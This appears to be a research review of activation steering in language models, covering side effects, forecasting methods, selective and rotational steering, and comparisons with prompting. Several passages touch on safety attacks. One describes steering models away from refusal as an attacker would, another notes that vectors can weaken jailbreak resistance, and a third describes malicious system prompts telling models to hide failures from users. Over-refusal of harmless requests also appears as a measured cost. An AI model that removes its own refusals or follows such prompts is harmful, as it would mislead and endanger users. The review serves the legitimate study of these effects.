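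Steering can also reduce social bias in models that process images with little effect on their performance. *GGSS* (2026) reports less race and gender bias in every model it tests, with little change on MMStar, a test of visual understanding and reasoning. When its method steered Pixtral 12B against race bias, the six MMStar scores changed by between −2.4 and +2.4 points, with an average change of −0.4. Researchers still have to find the right steering strength for each model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which steers six models of 14 to 70 billion parameters against dialect bias, compares strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 on validation data before its final test.

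### Is bias cheaper to steer than refusal?

Steering against bias and steering for refusal lower exam scores by widely overlapping amounts. Siddique and colleagues' bias steering lowered MMLU by 4 points, less than the 10 points Phi-3 Mini lost at O'Brien and colleagues' milder refusal setting. But strong bias steering lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 23 points, while Assogba and colleagues' refusal method lowered scores by only 1 to 3. These differences probably have more to do with the model, method and strength than with the target behaviour.

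A refusal vector makes a model turn down harmless requests, and a bias vector can similarly make it abstain on questions with clear answers. Studies that report only a bias score and MMLU miss this effect, so they understate how much bias steering reduces helpfulness.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five methods to bias and refusal in three models and found refusal easier to change. This doesn't settle the matter, because they steered the models *away* from refusal, as an attacker would. They didn't steer towards refusal because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything, and because their models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. They also advise caution in comparing behaviours that start from different scores.

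The model's starting point matters because steering has the most effect in the middle of the alignment curve. Mistral 7B answered about half of its BBQ questions correctly before steering, so many of its answers may have needed only weak steering. A jailbroken model that almost always complies needs much stronger steering, and would lose more helpfulness even if the two vectors did equal damage per unit of steering strength.

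Wolf and colleagues come closest to comparing the damage per unit of steering, because they steered the same base model against both harm and racism. Their racism vectors produced twice as much noise in the logits as their harm vectors, which would mean that steering against bias does more damage. But they also added the racism vectors at about twice as many layers, which could explain the whole difference.

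## Which other abilities and behaviours change, and can this be predicted?

Steering a model towards one behaviour changes many others. Much of this change is systematic, because the same side effects appear on new prompts and grow roughly in proportion to the steering coefficient. Wolf and colleagues, however, assume in their quadratic law that steering makes unrelated answers more or less likely at random. This assumption may be accurate enough for exam questions, but it is wrong for behaviours such as giving unrequested advice. Researchers can now partly predict the direction of side effects without steering the model, but they are worse at predicting the size.

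### Measuring every behaviour against every other

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the most complete measurements. It covers 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers made a mean-difference vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, then checked whether it changed the intended behaviour. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model passed this check.

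They ran each vector at five coefficients, within a range where the text stayed coherent. The model answered 96 prompts four times at each coefficient, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to one behaviour's ratings against the coefficient. The average slope over all prompts is one entry in their cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each model's matrix required about 128,000 answers.

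If side effects were random noise, with steering raising a behaviour on some prompts and lowering it about as much on others, the average slope would be close to zero. But a third of the slopes for Gemma 3 4B, and about half for the other two models, differed from zero by more than chance would explain, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of coefficients. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

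Most side effects were also close to linear. A statistical test rejected a straight-line fit in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fit only slightly.

Many of the side effects follow a single pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Vectors that make a model take more initiative also make it give more examples, explain more steps and write less concisely. Response length alone explains at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't just the result of a judge rewarding long answers. But about half of the significant entries hardly change when the researchers remove the pattern.

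The ratings are less certain. A second judge model, from a different family, ranked answers in nearly the same order. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings matched those scores closely enough to meet the paper's standard on only four behaviours.

### Two behaviours, two directions

The largest side effect in Gemma 3 4B came from a vector for explaining the policy behind a refusal. Moving from the most negative coefficient to the most positive raised the rating for initiative, which measures unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. The range is symmetric, so going from no steering to the maximum accounts for half of this, about 0.55 points. At half the maximum coefficient, the effect would be 0.27 points if it grows linearly with the coefficient, or 0.14 if it grows quadratically.

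Steering towards each of two behaviours can have opposite effects on the other. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Of the pairs in which steering towards each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% showed opposite effects like these.

Developers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is their dot product when both have length 1. This can't work when steering one behaviour affects the other more than the reverse, because the similarity is the same whichever vector comes first.

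An invented example with two-number states shows how the asymmetry can arise. Let the vector for thoroughness be v₁ = (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty be v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.6, which suggests that each behaviour should increase the other. But the direction that best *changes* a behaviour need not be the direction along which one can best *detect* it. Suppose an answer's thoroughness depends on the state's component along r₁ = (0.6, −0.8), and its disclosure of uncertainty on the component along r₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Then

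effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty: v₁ · r₂ = 0.8

effect of steering uncertainty on thoroughness: v₂ · r₁ = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

Each vector still increases its own behaviour, by 0.6 and 0.96.

In the measured matrices, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit. The best variant the researchers tried reached 23%. This agrees with Raj's finding that similarity only weakly predicts the sign of a side effect.

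Similarity to the refusal vector was no better as a safety check, since it did not correlate positively with a vector's actual effect on refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors made for other purposes can nevertheless weaken or strengthen a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

The forecasting method in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* also distinguishes between changing a behaviour and detecting it. The researchers collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and recorded the hidden states at the layer where they would steer and at another four or five layers later. For each behaviour j, they fitted a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's rating from the later state. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later state from the earlier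 one.

The forecast for the effect of steering vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

W estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j the result contains. A positive number predicts an increase in that behaviour. The method doesn't require running a steered model, and it works for behaviours that have no steering vector of their own.

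The next table shows how well different methods ranked the side effects of a new vector. The scores are rank correlations with the measured effects, across the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could reliably detect.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
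| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast does better than cosine similarity but much worse than the measurements would allow. Copying from a similar vector does better than the forecast but requires an already measured matrix. Most of the forecast's error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and replaced W's estimate with the actual change in the hidden state, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.45 in Gemma 3 12B and fell slightly in the other two models.

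The paper emphasises how well the method predicts whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. However, the appendix shows that cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of the effects it ranked highest, and the difference between cosine similarity and the paper's method could be due to chance.

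A simple list of the behaviours that changed most under earlier vectors identifies large side effects more accurately than the forecast does, because some behaviours change a lot whatever the vector is for. In Gemma 3 4B, six of the nine strongest effects were on initiative or the use of examples. A developer with a new vector would do well to test the behaviours on the list first, then use the forecast to choose what else to test.

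### Safety behaviours can change while reasoning doesn't

Reduced initiative is mostly an annoyance, but Siu and colleagues found larger changes in behaviours that matter for safety. *SteeringSafety* covers 18 datasets in nine areas, including sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured the effects on the other behaviours. In their standard setup, they rejected any combination of layer and steering coefficient that noticeably changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions.

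With that filter, scores on reasoning questions typically changed by less than 2 percentage points. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, changed most, with a 76% deterioration in the worst case. A developer who protected only exam scores could have approved these settings without noticing the changes in social behaviour.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B, with the largest shifts reaching 28% and 25%. Suppressing refusal seriously damaged moral judgement in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected it in Qwen2.5 7B. So even if side effects are consistent within a model, testing one model is of little help in predicting them in another.

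Some side effects were improvements. For example, one method that reduced hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B also improved some of its social behaviours. The benchmark's summary score, entanglement, does not distinguish gains from losses because it is the square root of the average squared change. Entanglement is 10 whether a model loses 10 points on each of two datasets or gains 10 on one and loses 10 on the other.

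Siu and colleagues only removed refusals, so their results don't show how steering *towards* refusal would affect sycophancy or morality. The methods that removed refusals best also deleted a direction from the hidden state instead of adding a vector.

### Feature steering at its default strength

Reasoning stayed largely intact in *SteeringSafety*, partly because the filter kept the interventions weak. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at its default strength. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny" and automatically chooses which sparse-autoencoder features to adjust and what values to give them.

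The experiments used 14 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, writing out its reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
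| | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than an instruction did, but accuracy fell by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Part of this drop may reflect missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

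The loss of accuracy varies widely between requests. When Auto Steer made Llama 3.1 8B more concise or diplomatic, accuracy was still 61%. It fell to 33% for "emotional", 32% for "humorous" and 25% for "educational", which is no better than guessing. With 171 questions, the drop to 61% could be due to chance, but the larger drops could not.

Sprejer and colleagues point out that the requests that harmed performance least were mostly for qualities that exam answers already have, while those that harmed it most usually asked for something absent from them. This difference may only reflect steering strength, because Auto Steer chooses its own values and the humorous vector may be larger than the diplomatic one. They tested only the default setting, so we can't tell from their results whether a weaker humorous vector would have been worth using.

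### When the prompt changes

Changing the prompt can change both the side effects and the gains of steering. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding and colleagues set a pass mark, or gate, for each of three tests. The first requires a large and stable effect on the target behaviour. The second allows a loss of at most 2 points on general benchmarks. The third requires the model to keep at least 80% of its score on the target behaviour when conditions change, for example when the prompt includes an added role or the question is encoded in Base64 (which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols).

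Ding and colleagues report results for refusal in four models, each tested with a mean-difference vector and a vector from a linear classifier. None of the eight combinations of model and vector passed the first gate. The mean-difference vector passed the second gate in every model, while the classifier vector did not pass it in any. Only the mean-difference vector in Gemma 7B passed the third gate.

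The third gate provides limited information about how well the steering works. With Base64, the average probability of the target answer fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight cases, about the same as guessing between two options, most likely because models this small can't reliably read Base64. A score that falls to 0.5 passes the third gate only if it started at 0.625 or lower, but the first gate requires at least 0.70. A model that can't read the encoded question therefore can't pass both gates, however well the steering works. Gemma 7B passed the third gate because its score started at only 0.58.

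Milder changes to the prompt give better evidence that steering is fragile. When Ding and colleagues labelled the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, the classifier vector's score on hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat dropped from 0.83 to 0.68. The unsteered score with the original labels was 0.59, so more than half of the gain may have depended on the format of the question. Other changes helped. For example, adding a role raised the mean-difference vector's refusal score in Llama 2 13B Chat from 0.75 to 0.86.

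### How averages hide linear costs

Results from the same benchmark show that an average can hide large differences. The table gives the change in Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over steering vectors for eight target behaviours. RACE is a set of school reading tests, and GLUE is a collection of short language tasks.

| Vector | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE | Average |
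|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Linear classifier | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 | −5.0 |
| Principal component | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 | −11.8 |

The principal-component vector reduced reading accuracy by 20 points but slightly raised the GLUE score, so its average change of −11.8 points matches neither result. Averaging over target behaviours also hides differences. The classifier vector lowered the four-benchmark average by 5 points overall, but by 11 when the target was refusal.

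Averaging across tasks can also make linear effects look quadratic. If steering changes accuracy by 2r − 0.5r² points on task A and by −2r − 0.5r² points on task B, the linear terms cancel and the average change is −0.5r² points.

| Coefficient r | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +2.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | −16.0 | −8.0 |

The average loss follows a parabola exactly, as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts, because the two linear terms cancel. But at a coefficient of 1, the score on task B falls by 2.5 points, five times the average loss, while the score on task A improves. Reducing the coefficient from 2 to 1 cuts the average loss to 25% of its previous value, but the loss on task B only to about 40%.

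A random-noise model can therefore describe a broad average reasonably well but predict changes in any particular ability poorly. The peaks near zero in Wolf and colleagues' three MMLU subjects suggest that the linear terms were small there. The cross-effect matrix shows that linear terms are common for behaviours, but it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Nobody has yet measured the linear terms for accuracy across many subjects and vectors.

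A developer can check for a linear effect by running each protected test twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and taking half the difference between the two scores. This cancels the quadratic part. For task B at a coefficient of 2, the scores change by −6 and +2, so the linear term is −4. The test set has to be large enough to distinguish a difference of that size from noise, and the coefficient small enough that higher-order terms don't matter.

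## Can the same gain be had at a lower cost?

Yes, steering can achieve the same gain with less loss of helpfulness than adding the same vector to every request. Steering only the requests and tokens that need it reduces the loss most. Learned vectors also give a better trade-off than mean differences, while the evidence for rotating the hidden state is weaker. A well-written prompt often reduces helpfulness even less. In a test of 23 methods on two small models, no steering method had a stronger effect than a good prompt without causing larger side effects. Steering is most useful where someone may override the prompt.

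### Steering only some requests

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a detector flags the request:

h′ = h + r·v if the detector flags the request, and h′ = h otherwise.

FairSteer, which steers only when a classifier finds signs of bias, is one example.

If steering lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 4 percentage points, a developer who steers only 5% of those questions loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points on average. Weakening the vector until the loss is this small would give up far more of the gain than steering selectively. If the loss grows with the square of the coefficient, reducing it from 4 points to 0.2 requires dividing the coefficient by √20, or about 4.5, which leaves only 22% of a gain that is linear in the coefficient.

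A detector preserves most of the gain if it finds most of the requests that need steering. But it will miss some of them and flag some harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of these and 4% of the harmless ones, it flags about 5% of all requests.

| | Steer everything | Perfect detector | Detector with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests steered | 100% | 1% | 4.9% |
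| Harmful requests left unsteered | None | None | 10% |
| Average loss on ordinary questions | 4 points | None | 0.16 points |

All of the loss on ordinary questions comes from false alarms, so doubling the false-alarm rate doubles the loss. Harmful requests that the detector misses reduce the gain instead. The detector is right 96% of the time, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that they still make up about 80% of the requests that are steered.

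The average loss of 0.16 points is also concentrated in one ordinary question in 25, which loses the full 4 points. The same people may be affected repeatedly, because false alarms aren't random. A nurse who asks about overdoses will trigger a harm detector more often than someone who asks for recipes. Misses aren't random either, since attackers will look for wordings that the detector doesn't flag. A standard test set may therefore underestimate a detector's error rates in actual use.

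Conditional steering helps most with requests that need a large vector. In the earlier example, raising a model's alignment score from −0.99 to zero was predicted to lower helpfulness by 14 points, which was too much at a weight of 20. With the detector above, the average loss falls to 0.56 points, or 0.11 after weighting, and the gain is still 0.89. Strong steering is now worthwhile if the steered answers remain readable.

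### Steering only some tokens

A developer can also decide for each token whether to steer it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, from April 2026, introduces two ways to do this. The researchers train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of, say, honest and dishonest answers. The classifier gives a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. Both methods steer a token only if the projection of its hidden state h onto this direction, p = h · v, is below m.

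The first method, Steer-to-Target-Projection, moves every token below the boundary to the same target s:

h′ = h + (s − p)·v, with s = μ + α·σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of honest answers, and α sets the strength. The second method, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, reflects the token across the boundary when α is 1 and pushes it further when α is larger:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p)·v.

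For example, suppose the boundary is 0, and honest and dishonest answers have average projections of +2 and −2. With σ = 0.5 and α = 2, the target is 3. The table shows where three tokens end up, with α = 1 for the mirror method. The fixed method adds 4, the gap between the two averages, to every token.

| Projection before steering | Fixed addition | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
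| −2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| +1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest difference is in the middle row. A token just below the boundary needs little or no correction. The mirror method moves it by 0.2, while the target method moves it by 3.1.

### The cost of correcting neutral text

The researchers tested all three methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They gave each model a malicious system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to either hide a failure from the affected user or dismiss people in distress. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that scored highest for honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at or above 90% of its normal level. The next table gives the results for Llama, whose MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

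| Target | Method | Honesty or compassion | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| | Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | About 69% |
| | Target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| | Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
| Compassion | None | 25 | 88 | 82.2% |
| | Fixed addition | 78 | 87 | About 75% |
| | Target method | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| | Mirror method | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

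With honesty steering, the target method lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points, more than adding the vector to every token did. On Llama, neutral text such as exam questions has projections near or below the honesty boundary, so the method corrected text that wasn't dishonest.

The chosen strength made this worse. At α = 36, the target lies 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average, so even a token that barely misses the boundary is pushed very far. (The standard deviation is that of averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do.) The mirror method moves such tokens very little, which probably explains why it lost only 3 points.

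The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios, so its training data did not show where neutral text falls. A developer could catch this early by checking what share of tokens in ordinary text falls below the boundary. A capability budget would also have caught it, but the researchers chose their settings without checking MMLU. In Qwen, honesty steering with the target method lowered MMLU accuracy by only about 0.6 points, so the problem comes from where Llama's boundary falls, not from the formula alone.

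The mirror method reduces MMLU accuracy less than the fixed addition does, partly because it raises honesty less. Llama's honesty score rose by 38 points with the mirror method and by 51 with the fixed addition. But if the honesty gain grew linearly with steering strength and the accuracy loss quadratically, a fixed addition weakened to gain only 38 points would still reduce MMLU accuracy by about 7 points, twice the mirror method's loss. The gains differed more in Qwen, where honesty rose from 31 to 80 with the fixed addition, to 66 with the target method and to 54 with the mirror method.

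A test on toxic system prompts provides stronger evidence, because the gains were similar and the researchers had not developed their methods on this behaviour. All three methods raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 20 to between 79 and 85. The researchers then compared the steered and unsteered models on AlpacaEval, in which a judge chooses between two answers to an open-ended instruction. At the strength that gave the best non-toxicity score, the fixed addition won only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The two selective methods won between 44% and 53% at every strength. The researchers measured toxicity and AlpacaEval at slightly different layers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

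Selective steering also reduced repetition. Over ten turns of steered conversation about distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed addition but stayed stable with the mirror method. The extra computation is negligible, since generating one token took between 60.6 and 61.3 milliseconds in every condition, including no steering.

Choosing tokens by position worked less well. When the researchers steered only the answer, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42, although coherence was about 2 points higher. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

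### Rotating the hidden state

Adding a vector usually changes the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, rotate the state instead, which keeps its length the same. Their method has four steps:

1. At each layer, compute the mean difference between positive and negative examples. Choose the one that is most similar, on average, to those of the other layers. This gives the direction b₁.
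2. Find a second direction, b₂, at right angles to b₁, from the first principal component of all the layers' mean differences. The two directions span a plane.
3. Select the layers where the average positive example has a projection onto b₁ of the opposite sign to the average negative one.
4. At those layers, rotate the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane by an angle θ, and leave the rest unchanged.

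If p is the part in the plane, the formula is

h′ = h − p + R(θ)p,

where R(θ) is an ordinary rotation in two dimensions. For example, let h = (3, 4, 12), with the first two numbers in the plane. Rotating by 90° gives (−4, 3, 12), and the length is 13 both before and after. Adding 5 to the first number instead gives (8, 4, 12), which has a length of 15.

A rotation can move the state by at most twice the length of p, which is 10 in this example. Adding a vector has no such limit, so it is easier to overdo. But a rotation can still weaken the prompt's influence, even though it keeps the state's length constant. Rotating a whole state by 45° towards a steering vector at right angles to it leaves 71% of the state's original component. Adding a vector of relative strength 1 and then normalising leaves the same share.

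The formula that Dang and Ngo print for Angular Steering, an earlier rotation method, preserves the length of the hidden state, although they argue that the method changes the length and so pushes the state outside its normal range. The formula replaces p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle, so at 90° the example becomes (0, 5, 12), which still has length 13. Selective Steering differs in that it turns every state by the same amount, whereas Angular Steering moves every state to the same angle in the plane. As a result, Selective Steering turns a state that already points in the right direction away from its target. It also selects which layers to steer, but not which requests.

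The rule for choosing layers is also rough. A layer passes if its average projections are −0.1 and +0.1, which barely differ, but fails if they are 5 and 9, a gap 20 times as large.

Dang and Ngo's method kept perplexity below their limit at all 36 angles they tried, on eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two versions of Angular Steering often exceeded that limit, especially in the smaller models. If the code for those versions follows the printed formula, the improvement must come from the choice of layers or from turning by a relative angle, not from preserving length. The abstract reports that the models kept about 100% of their general capabilities, but each of the five benchmarks has only 100 questions, so a loss of several points on any one of them could easily go unnoticed. Dang and Ngo tested control by making models refuse less, so their results don't show how much safety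 a defender would gain.

Spherical Steering, which You, Deng and Chen presented in 2026, rotates the whole state along the shortest path towards a target direction. If φ is the angle between the state and the target, rotating by a fraction t of that angle gives

h′ = |h| · [sin((1 − t)φ)·ĥ + sin(tφ)·v] / sin φ,

where ĥ is the state scaled to length 1. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the state points exactly at the target.

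Yang and colleagues tested Spherical Steering in SteerScope, the benchmark they published in October 2026. They asked a judge model to score, from 0 to 2, how clearly each answer expressed a target concept. In Gemma 2 9B, the method raised this score by only 0.03, no more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the score by 0.08 but lowered fluency, scored on the same scale, by 0.23. These results cover one layer and one task, so the method may do better elsewhere, but they show that preserving an activation's length doesn't guarantee a good trade-off.

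### Training the model to tolerate the vector

All these methods leave the model's weights alone. In 2024, Stickland and colleagues proposed the opposite in *Steering without side effects*: keep the vector and change the model, so that steering no longer disturbs its ordinary answers. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, then trains a second copy on harmless prompts with the vector switched on. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

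Σ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

where P(i) is the original model's probability for token i and Q(i) is the steered model's. The divergence is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

If the original model gives four answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and steering changes these to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. Training adjusts the weights to bring the divergence closer to zero. The training prompts are all harmless, so training does not directly target the vector's effect on harmful prompts.

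The gain remains only if the model learns to cancel the vector on harmless prompts but not on harmful ones. The weights must then distinguish between the two, as the detector does, and can make the same mistakes. A model that learned to cancel the vector on every prompt would also have zero divergence, but steering would have no effect. Steering also becomes less convenient, since a new vector or a much larger coefficient may require more training.

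### Learned vectors with gates

A mean difference describes how two sets of examples differ, but nothing in its calculation checks what happens when someone adds it to a running model. Training can optimise the vector for that effect directly. It can also learn a gate, a small function that sets the strength separately for each token:

h′ = h + r·g(h)·v.

A learned gate scales the steering push at each token. If the gate is 0.9 at a token where the answer could turn towards the target concept and 0.05 at a token in the middle of an unrelated clause, the second token gets about one eighteenth of the push that the first gets. The methods from April 2026 also treat tokens differently, but they use a rule fixed in advance. Training a gate can produce a better rule if the training data support one.

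PSR, by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), works in this way and learns to imitate the effect of a written instruction. Yang and colleagues tested one version that acts at every layer and one that acts at a single layer. The next table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 9B on English prompts. All three columns show changes in scores that range from 0 to 2. Relevance measures whether the answer still addresses the user's instruction.

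| Method | Gain in target concept | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

PSR at every layer had three times the effect of the mean difference and reduced relevance about half as much. Steering at every layer also degraded responses less than steering at one, possibly because several small changes disturb the model less than one large one. The contrast was sharper in Gemma 2 2B, where steering at one layer lowered fluency by 0.38 points, while steering at every layer lowered it by only 0.07 and had a larger effect.

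Training needs more data than taking mean differences does. With 144 labelled examples per concept, PSR at every layer did slightly better than the written prompt on a score that combines all three measures. In a separate test with only 24 examples, it did worse than the prompt in both models. Mean differences reach much of their full effect with a few examples, but that effect is smaller.

### Steering against a good prompt

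AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts and found that steering did worst. It measured side effects only through relevance and fluency, so it couldn't detect a loss of knowledge or an increase in refusals. PSR has since beaten prompting on AxBench's combined score, but it may have larger side effects that AxBench doesn't measure.

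SteerScope uses eleven measures of steering's side effects: relevance, fluency, MMLU, easy mathematics problems, language understanding, strict instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of bias on BBQ, jailbreak success and refusals of harmless requests. For each measure, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, reverse the sign where lower is better, and divide by the range of the scale. The composite score is the unweighted average of the eleven results.

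For example, suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, which counts as 0.20. MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 62% (0.08), refusals of harmless requests rise from 5% to 7% (0.02), and jailbreak success falls from 10% to 4% (−0.06). If nothing else changes, the composite score is 0.24/11, or about 0.02. Averaging lets improvements cancel losses, and it can hide a large loss on one measure among small losses on the other ten.

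PSR at every layer raised the target concept by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. Its composite scores were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the measures got worse by an average of 11% and 12% of their range. Across all 19 steering methods and all strengths, every setting that expressed the concept more clearly than the written prompt also had a higher composite score. Some methods, including PSR, had a stronger effect than the prompt, and a developer who needs that effect may accept the larger average decline.

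Equal weights are arbitrary, since few developers care equally about mathematics and jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In both models, the prompt remained unbeaten with more than 99.8% of the sets. When they drew weights that favoured only a few measures, the share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. A developer who cares about only a few measures might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt, though usually none does.

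The choice of models and tasks is a more serious limitation. Gemma 2 2B and 9B are small models from 2024, and their results may not apply to much larger ones. The 500 concepts come from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, and most are neutral topics rather than safety behaviours. A chat model readily mentions a neutral topic when asked, which favours prompting. SteerScope doesn't test whether a model keeps following a written prompt when a user argues against it.

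Yang and colleagues also ran every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 48% of the way through the larger model but 77% of the way through the smaller one. Studies that searched for the best layer usually found it before the 77% point, so the smaller model's results may understate how well those methods can work.

Prompting also preserves more helpfulness than steering only if the prompt is good. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than those tested, wrote the prompts for each concept, whereas the one-sentence prompt just told the model to include the concept even if it made no sense. In the larger of the two models tested, the one-sentence prompt had a slightly stronger effect than PSR but lost two and a half times as much relevance.

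Prompting also carried over better to other languages. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the mean-difference vector, Gemma 2 2B expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. With the written prompt, the loss of relevance rose only from 0.11 to 0.20. A vector that stays within a limit on capability loss in English may therefore exceed it in another language.

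### When weak steering raises other scores

Some weak vectors in SteerScope slightly improved scores they weren't meant to affect. If these gains were random noise, the reversed vectors would be just as likely to produce them. But when Yang and colleagues reversed vectors that had raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, the gains disappeared or became losses.

These gains fit the linear side effects described earlier, which can help one task and harm another. A weak vector may therefore lower performance on some tests but not on others.

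### Fine-tuning as many small steps

Wolf and colleagues suggest that their theory may also apply to fine-tuning, because one step of preference learning is equivalent to steering with a coefficient equal to the learning rate. Preference learning trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. The simplest case, with one-token answers, shows the connection. As in the proof of Theorem 1, the softmax's sum cancels, so

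ln(P_good / P_bad) = h · (u_good − u_bad),

where u_good and u_bad are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. The fastest way to increase this by changing h is to move along u_good − u_bad. A step of size η therefore gives

h′ = h + η·(u_good − u_bad),

which is a steering step. Real training changes the weights rather than h itself, so the resulting movement differs from one request to another.

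Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better than steering does. Steering takes one large step in one direction, which they assume adds random noise to everything else. Fine-tuning takes many small steps, usually on several behaviours, and their sum needn't act like noise.

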